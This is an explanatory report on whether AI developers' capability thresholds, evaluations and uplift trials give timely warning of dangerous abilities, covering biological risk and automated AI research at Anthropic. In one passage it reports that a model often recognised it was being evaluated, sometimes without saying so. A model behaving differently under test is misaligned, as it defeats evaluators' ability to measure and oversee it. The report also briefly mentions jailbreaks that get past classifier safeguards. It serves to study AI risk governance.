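# Can Pre-Set Capability Thresholds Give Timely Warning of Dangerous AI?

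## How is a capability threshold meant to give warning?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Their developers worry that a model could become capable enough to help someone do great harm, for instance by coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon. Since 2023, several of these companies have responded by setting capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, described in advance by a company or government, at which stronger safeguards or other action should follow. Describing it early lets people argue about what to do before a finished product is waiting for release.

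A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. Much of this protection is for the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy of them can run the model and strip out its safety training. To judge how close a model is to a threshold, developers and government institutes run evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do. METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations, gave an early statement of the idea of a safety framework in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer specifies what level of ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework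 in 2024.

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, argued for it to a wider public in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes pledges or rules under which, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it has to. Karnofsky had a stake in the matter, which he disclosed: he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

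### The novice and the weapon

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and fewer still would want to. He cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome. A model that advised as well as a human expert would make that knowledge available to anyone who could use the model.

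Karnofsky calls the capability in the "if" part of the commitment a tripwire capability. His example is the ability to advise a malicious person, back and forth, until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In footnotes, he suggests that the person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean better than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, so someone would have to decide that before applying even this example, which he made more specific than Anthropic's wording at the time.

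The developer then needs two safeguards. It may offer the model only in ways that reliably keep the dangerous advice from a determined user, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get the weights. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model, or even keep it. Neither safeguard was easy in 2024. Users could "jailbreak" models, using certain patterns of dialogue to get them to break their own rules, and even a jailbreak-proof model would be unsafe if its weights were stolen. Developers need a warning because of this difficulty. If the safeguards were quick and easy, developers could add them at the first hint of danger.

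Karnofsky also saw a political use for thresholds. People who expect a capability soon and people who doubt that it will ever arrive can sign the same commitment, because the doubters expect to have to do little more than the testing. A company that expects the capability in a given number of years can also work backwards from that date to decide whom to hire and what to build.

### From test result to trigger

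Researchers could settle whether a model has the capability by giving determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, telling them to make and release a particular weapon, and comparing their results with those of a control group that has only textbooks and search engines. This experiment would be too dangerous to run, so Karnofsky considers a series of progressively less direct substitutes.

In the test closest to the real task, volunteers work in a laboratory with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that people cannot transmit, on tasks as hard as the hardest parts of the real one. This is still slow and expensive. In a variant, a human expert stands in for a future model and advises the volunteers over Slack, a workplace chat program. This doesn't test an actual model, but it shows where advice helps most, and the transcripts can supply questions for automated tests. The least realistic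 tests are quick sets of questions about chemistry and biology, which were the most common kind of evaluation when Karnofsky wrote.

Quick tests are informative mainly when the model fails them. A model that cannot answer an expert's questions is unlikely to be a good substitute for the expert, but one that answers them all may still be far from able to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. So as models improve, developers can no longer rely on quick tests for reassurance and have to run slower ones, when they may have the least time to do so. Tests can also understate a model's ability if it appears only after better prompting, further training or access to more tools, or overstate it if the model memorised something similar to the test.

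In Karnofsky's account, a threshold gives warning through a buffer, a gap between the test result that triggers action and the threshold itself. Developers act when the capability seems near rather than waiting until it is plainly present. In its first RSP, which Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that crossed the trigger point between two tests would still fall short of the threshold.

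### Which capabilities to watch

Companies had so far published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. In December 2024 Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggested five criteria:

- A plausible account connects the capability to a risk that society does not already face.
- Cutting that risk to a low level could take difficult safeguards.
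- Without them the potential damage is very high: a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage criterion must be met even after society reacts. AI-assisted fraud might fall short because banks would improve detection after early incidents, before the losses grew too large. Six candidates remained, each with an outline of how to test for it.

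| Candidate tripwire capability | Demanding test that Karnofsky outlines |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on a basic chemical or biological weapon | Amateurs attempt comparable laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in |
| Lifting moderately resourced state weapons programmes to the level of a top expert team | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need the best specialists |
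| Raising a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services | Cyber experts use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to it |
| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws | Vulnerability researchers get early access, and evaluators watch their rate of discovery |
| Making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective | A randomised trial compares an AI-led campaign with traditional methods |
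| Doing the work of a top AI company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically accelerating AI progress | Models attempt real research tasks, and developers track the overall pace of progress |

Karnofsky acknowledges that the evidence behind the list is uneven. For biological weapons, he can cite COVID-19, which cost trillions of dollars. For software flaws, he cites the 2017 NotPetya attack, which cost an estimated $10 billion, and he thinks the case for both hacking entries is probably weaker. The last row also has a timing problem, because the overall pace of progress is a lagging indicator. It shows a change only after it has happened, so it could confirm an acceleration but hardly give advance notice of one.

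Karnofsky calls the tests in the right-hand column limit evals. They are the hardest tests of a dangerous capability that anyone could, in principle, run and use within a year or so. A model that passes one might still lack the capability, since helping a volunteer in a controlled trial differs from helping a terrorist. But because no harder test would be available to settle the question, he argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly. Limit evals also guide the design of the cheap tests, because a good cheap test is one that a model must pass before it could pass the limit eval.

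### How early is early enough?

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a developer needs nine months to build its safeguards and two months to run and interpret the tests. It then needs warning eleven months before a model reaches the threshold. If the relevant ability doubles every four months, the model will be 2.75 doublings short at that point, or at about 15 percent of the threshold level. If the ability doubles every two months, the model will be 5.5 doublings short, or at about 2 percent.

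A developer might find something worth measuring at 15 percent. At 2 percent the model would probably look harmless on any test that resembled the real task, and a trigger set that low would go off for many models that pose no danger. The example is also optimistic, since it assumes that ability grows smoothly along a single scale and allows only two months for testing, when a limit eval that nobody has yet built could take much longer.

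The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's sixfold buffer, on the crude assumption that ability rises in proportion to effective compute. A factor of six is about 2.6 doublings, which gives ten months of warning at the slower pace and five at the faster. The gap between tests could use up most of that time. A model just below the trigger at one test might be at nearly four times the trigger by the next, which leaves a factor of 1.5, or a little over two months at the slower pace.

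Pausing is supposed to make up for short warning. A developer that will stop needs only enough warning to stop in time, because it can build its safeguards during the pause. Longer warning matters more when a developer will not stop, and it also matters to governments, which usually cannot write and pass a law in a few months. In September 2024, Karnofsky thought policymakers might have practices mature enough to base regulation on in "two or so years", or around autumn 2026.

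Karnofsky also proposed that early voluntary commitments could contain an escape clause, under which a developer may stop complying if someone outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. Under the METR wording he recommends, the developer must first have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk, and must then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work is no longer safe. He hoped the clause was unlikely to be needed, because the likely leaders of the next generation had all shown interest in if-then commitments. Still, a developer that might invoke the clause cannot count on a pause to give it more time. Worry about less careful rivals became Anthropic's main justification for rewriting its RSP in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

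### What Karnofsky conceded

Karnofsky wrote that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments would be ready to contain them. He warned that many of the tests of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two, and he did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities. He thought the approach a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, and he accepted that the worst risks might be ones nobody had yet thought of. Strong security for model weights might help even with those risks, since it is useful against many different dangers.

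His most important concession about warning is that evaluators will probably never be able to fully rule out that a model has a dangerous capability. A model's failure to reach a threshold in testing is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that evaluations cannot put an upper bound on what a model can do or reliably forecast what later models will do, and a buffer depends on such a forecast.

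In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) grants that the companies' commitments were often vague and thinly justified. He defends them as first versions to try out and revise, as software companies do with their products, because waiting for rigorous science could take decades. That is a fair defence of publishing early, but a threshold that is still vague can't give a precise warning. By February 2026 he had come to think it a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough for companies and late enough to move governments.

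### Would people recognise a warning?

A threshold also depends on people treating the result as a reason to act, and whether they would was disputed years before the first safety framework. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no sign will convince everyone that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is near until it exists.

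Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10 percent of the time. He concludes that people hold back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so no one is embarrassed to leave. He expects that signs of AGI will always be open to argument, like the smoke.

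Yudkowsky's other evidence is historical and anecdotal. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. These cases are hand-picked, and Yudkowsky grants that people who say "decades" are often right, but he argues that being right and being wrong feel the same at the time. He also once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. One predicted that scores on Winograd schemas, a test of common-sense language understanding, would not reach 80 or 90 percent. Within months, an unexpected advance had brought scores closer to that range, though they stayed below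 80 percent.

Yudkowsky criticized the plan to wait for some unspecified future sign. An if-then commitment improves on that plan by specifying the sign and the response in advance. One reader of his essay commented, along similar lines, that people obey fire alarms partly because they have drilled since childhood, so even a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone might work as an alarm if people had trained to respond to it. But Yudkowsky's objection applies again once a test result comes in. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, much of what people concluded was that chess was easier for machines than they had supposed. Anyone who dislikes the result of a biology test can likewise conclude that the test was easier than it seemed.

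Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) are more hopeful. In *Artificial Canaries*, they think researchers can find early warning signs systematically, and they call these signs canaries, after the birds that once warned miners of bad air. In their method, experts from many fields first list the milestones on the way to some event. The experts then draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second. The canaries are the milestones that have many arrows leading from them or that all progress must pass through.

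In a trial, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about what kept machine learning short of human-level performance to draw up a map of milestones. They identified three canaries: representing information in separate, recombinable parts; flexible memory; and reasoning about things that cannot be seen, such as intentions. However, they drew the map's arrows themselves, without the group deliberation the method relies on, and they call the map "far from definitive". The trial illustrates how one might choose a warning sign, but it did not test whether people would agree that the sign had appeared, which Yudkowsky doubted.

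Cremer and Whittlestone would rather set a low threshold and accept false alarms than miss a real warning, and they want citizens as well as experts to use the time a warning gives them. Their method cannot yet estimate how long that would be. They admit that they assume a lag between milestones, and that in some cases very rapid progress could follow a canary. They left adding timescales to the arrows between milestones for later work.

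## Can tests show that a model is near a threshold?

As Karnofsky noted, a quick test such as a virology exam is informative mainly when a model fails it. Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators see a 10 percent chance that a new model could guide an amateur to a biological weapon. Suppose also that a model with that ability would pass the exam 95 percent of the time, and a model without it 60 percent of the time. If the new model fails, the chance drops to a little over 1 percent. If it passes, the chance rises only to 15 percent. Once nearly every new model passes, dangerous or not, evaluators learn almost nothing from the exam.

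Until early 2025, companies could help rule out the danger by pointing to biology tests on which models did worse than experts. Then OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by one of the researchers behind a large laboratory trial.

### The decision of May 2025

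That spring, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared its members' biological thresholds in its *Issue Brief* (2025). The thresholds had largely converged on a model that significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. Anthropic assumed these people had funding and up to a year, and compared them with people using the online resources available in 2023. OpenAI's baseline was the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold would be met if a model made a poorly resourced attacker substantially more able to cause mass casualties. None of the three companies put a number on "significant" or its equivalent. The Forum left that to developers' judgement, and thought a single evaluation was unlikely to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold.

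In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3, its stricter set of safeguards. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, report that Anthropic called this step "precautionary and provisional". Scores had risen so far that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model was over the threshold, though it had not established this.

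Anthropic's most realistic evidence came from a planning exercise. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) puts the groups at eight to ten people each. It lists no such trial for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), people with only the internet scored 25 percent, and people who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set its ASL-3 trigger at 2.8 times, or a score of 70 percent. But it reports the 63 percent as plus or minus 13 points, so the true figure could have been on either side of the trigger. All the participants made critical mistakes. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 reached 1.7 times, and Anthropic left it under the older safeguards.

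Other companies soon faced the same kind of decision. In July 2025 OpenAI applied the safeguards for its biological threshold to ChatGPT agent, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert level that the company had set below its threshold.

Nine months after the decision, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about the real risk, even though its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 48 percent on a virology exam on which human experts score 22 percent. The company did not know how skilled an attacker would be, and it could test only harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. Experts also disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained from laboratory work.

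Anthropic had also stopped running the planning exercise on its most capable models. These models got ASL-3 safeguards anyway, so the company saved the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need ASL-3. That was a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it meant the company collected less evidence that might have shown the risk was high.

### The laboratory trial

A trial in a real laboratory, close to what Karnofsky called a limit eval, could have moved the argument in either direction. Anthropic (2026) mentioned when it announced version 3.0 of its RSP that it had supported an extensive trial of this kind, but did not name it. The most likely candidate is the research group Active Site's trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, helped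 fund it, and the paper thanks Anthropic staff for their help. The match is not certain, because Karnofsky still described the results of Anthropic's trial as forthcoming six days after the paper's date.

Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught either group how to do the work. The main measure was how many people completed all three core steps towards making a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

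Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) succeeded. In the AI group, 69 percent managed to grow cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also grew them about six days sooner on average, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

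That range is consistent with AI making novices somewhat worse and with AI more than doubling their success. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants had a stocked laboratory and did the steps as separate exercises, which made their job easier than an attacker's. But they had only eight weeks, while Anthropic's threshold allows an attacker up to a year.

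The result still led some of the people it surprised to lower their estimates of the risk. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, estimates of biological risk moved closer together after respondents saw the result and one another's forecasts. The trial also gives a reason to distrust computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices did much better with AI on biology tasks that they could complete at a computer.

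But the evidence came late. Four new frontier models launched while the trial was running, and its results appeared six months after the last session, when Anthropic had already moved from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. METR reports that the project took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, while a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The METR author suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the quick tests that companies run on each model in between. That would work only for releases that a company can partly reverse by tightening the safeguards later, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights.

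### Two lines instead of one

Anthropic called its position a "zone of ambiguity". Its quick tests no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low, but it had no strong argument that the risk was high either.

A developer loses the ability to show that its model is safe before it can show anyone else that the model is dangerous, and the gap may be long. Karnofsky feared that if a developer stopped work as soon as it could no longer show safety, most people would think it was raising a false alarm. He therefore gave up on a single risk line that would both prompt companies to act in time and persuade governments.

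But a buffer exists so that developers act before they have proof, and Anthropic did so in May 2025 when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen a conversation and block dangerous content. Anthropic credits the RSP with pushing it to build them, and Karnofsky himself believes that the company's systems would be less resistant to jailbreaks without a policy like it. By February 2026 Anthropic knew of no public jailbreak that reliably defeated the classifiers, although more than 100 outside hackers a month were trying to find one for bounties of up to $45,000.

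This is mostly the company's account of its own work, and the protection had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover the company's contractors for eleven months. Anthropic did not notice the gap at the time, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blogger's reading of the document that disclosed it.

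The reply works when a company is deciding whether to protect its own model. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that its model needed them. The same uncertainty is a poor argument for asking a rival or a government to do something costly, and Anthropic concedes that it made for "a weak external case". Anthropic could afford ASL-3, but where safeguards are much more expensive, a developer may need as much persuading as a government does.

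### The same problem one threshold higher

Anthropic's next biological threshold, CB-2, concerns expert-backed teams making weapons worse than any seen before. Some critics think this was always the more important question. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the Active Site trial, argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first.

Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 placed the model below the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic then released the public version, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

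So Anthropic again acted while in doubt, this time without a threshold that required it to. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* objects that this leaves protection to the company's discretion. Nobody can ethically run the decisive test, so its author expects even developers acting in good faith to lean towards "not crossed". The author proposes lower warning levels tied to particular bottlenecks in making a weapon. Protections would then depend on evidence that is available, though each new level would need its own definition and test.

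*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agreed that the next model, Mythos 5.1, probably fell short of CB-2. But it found that the judgement might rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check.

### Ability that a test does not bring out

A model's failure on a test is reassuring only if the testers gave it the chance to do its best. The September reviewers suspect that Anthropic did not do this in one of its automated tests, a task in designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes), which cost about $50. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and they want Anthropic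 to show how the score changes with a larger budget.

The laboratory trial may also have understated what models could do. Four in ten participants in the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so light use alone probably does not explain the result.

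Some gains appear only after release, as users learn how to work with a model and other companies build tools on top of it. Anthropic also removed some hazardous material from its training data, but thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the effect with further training. A buffer has to allow for these gains as well as for the next model. Evaluators must also consider whether a model behaves differently under test, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 fairly often recognised that it was being evaluated, sometimes without mentioning it.

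### Running out of hard tasks

Even a well-run test stops being useful when models can do nearly everything in it. METR tests models on tasks, mainly in software, and measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, since the test had too few longer tasks. The 95 percent interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

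The top of that interval is about six and a half times the bottom. If time horizons doubled every four months, the difference would be almost eleven months of progress, which is as much warning as the developer in the earlier example needed. Longer tasks would narrow the interval, but they are slow to make because someone has to find out how long a person takes to do them.

Biology has the same shortage. Every recent Claude model beats the experts on the virology exam, so Anthropic now reports the score only to show the trend. The September review found no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. rud.is reports that by August, Anthropic's best tests of automated AI research could no longer measure further gains either. As more tests reach this point, verdicts depend more on the opinions of a few experts, which are slow to collect and hard for outsiders to check. Biology may be especially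 hard to test. The biosecurity group SecureBio argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that biological ability is harder to observe and measure than hacking ability, for which the danger level was better defined and the warning signs were relatively clear.

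## Have dangerous capabilities been recognised in time?

Outside biology, two AI abilities advanced far enough in 2026 to show how early a developer notices danger. Anthropic had a threshold for one of them, speeding up AI research and development (R&D), but not for the other, hacking.

Automated R&D also affects how soon models reach every other threshold. If AI doubles the pace at which models improve, a danger that seemed nine months away will arrive in four and a half months.

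### A definition that kept changing

Anthropic first set a threshold for this ability in October 2024 and has since redefined it four times.

| In force from | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI fully automates entry-level AI research, or dramatically speeds up the scaling of AI |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
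| April 2026 | AI could replace Anthropic's research staff, or progress runs at double the pace expected without significant help from AI |
| July 2026 | As in April, but the doubled pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help |

The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified in Version 3.1 that it meant overall progress.

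Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, gives two ways to reach the threshold. The first, replacement, is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second, acceleration, has three conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline pace. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. And the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

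Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, a ninefold gain in all. A year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace.

The July change dealt with a case that had come up in discussion. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools keep it steady. Under the April wording, progress is running at double the pace expected without AI, so the first condition holds. Anthropic did not want to count this case, because a steady pace gives little reason to expect runaway progress. It therefore added a second baseline, the fastest progress it had observed over at least three model generations without significant AI help.

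That correction is reasonable, but it made the threshold harder to reach. It also took effect a week before the date by which METR later thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. A company is supposed to define a threshold before anyone knows whether its models have crossed it, but Anthropic was still defining this one as the result came in. Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

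### The first signs

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of the threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as negative. It had also argued mainly about full automation, overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research well before that point. METR asked for more leading indicators, which are measures that change before the overall pace of progress does.

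One such measure is how much AI speeds up individual researchers, but people are bad at judging this. In April there was talk of a fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic from its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it is very unlikely that AI was as useful to the company as making its technical staff four times as fast at everything.

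Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, covered its models as of July 15. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that Claude now produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its products, and that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It was fairly confident that its faster progress in 2025 had other causes, but believed that AI had since become a key factor in keeping up the pace. Outsiders were poorly placed to judge this because Anthropic was using an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one and that it did not plan to release, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported.

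### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, studying how much AI was accelerating the company's work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

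*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the August report. Anthropic had told the public that the acceleration was "less than a factor of 2". That was literally true, but it implied a precision that nobody had, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic had privately said its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

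The wider study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a study team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free, and they did not try the unreleased models.

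Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Their main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

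The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other choices of method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later gain, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later speed-up look larger. These possibilities don't overturn the finding that progress sped up, but the public numbers are not enough to determine whether Anthropic's figure was above or below two.

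The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure.

Readers can check little of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered and kept control of its own conclusions, but it conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

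### Had Anthropic already crossed the line?

The day after the study came out, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. In Cotra's view, the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

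Her reading is compatible with that of the researchers who leaned the other way, because they were judging July's models and she was judging the evidence up to October. It requires treating "about twice" as twice and accepting METR's comparison period as the right baseline.

Cotra also estimated how much faster researchers must have become for overall progress to double. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If AI speeds up only algorithmic progress, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain in output needs four to nine times the labour. Cotra rounds this up to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last.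 She stresses that a much higher or lower figure is plausible.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up in October at about twelvefold on average, though METR treated this as very loose evidence. If Cotra's model is roughly right, even the fourfold gain that seemed so unlikely in April would have been at the low end of what is needed to double the pace. So someone waiting for that doubling would already have missed a very large change in how the company worked.

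The threshold's last condition, that the trend should point to further acceleration, is the hardest to judge. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

### Crossing by forecast

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these weeks, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. On October 26, it warned in its prospectus that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On November 2, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the automated-R&D threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by its general pace and by "what we expect from future models".

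Anthropic had not based this conclusion on its current models. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also thought the model was not close to replacing its research staff. These assessments are consistent with the conclusion because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes.

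Anthropic needs to be able to take expectations into account because, as it told investors, much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an index of AI ability normally rises 15 points a year and that the pace suddenly doubles. After a month, the index is only 1.25 points above the old trend. If individual models scatter by four points around the trend, the gap takes more than three months to become as large as the scatter. The real delay is longer, because the index moves only when a new model is ready to test, and the faster research that produced the model happened earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

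Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimated acceleration for Anthropic rose from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to about 1.9 when recent internal models were added.

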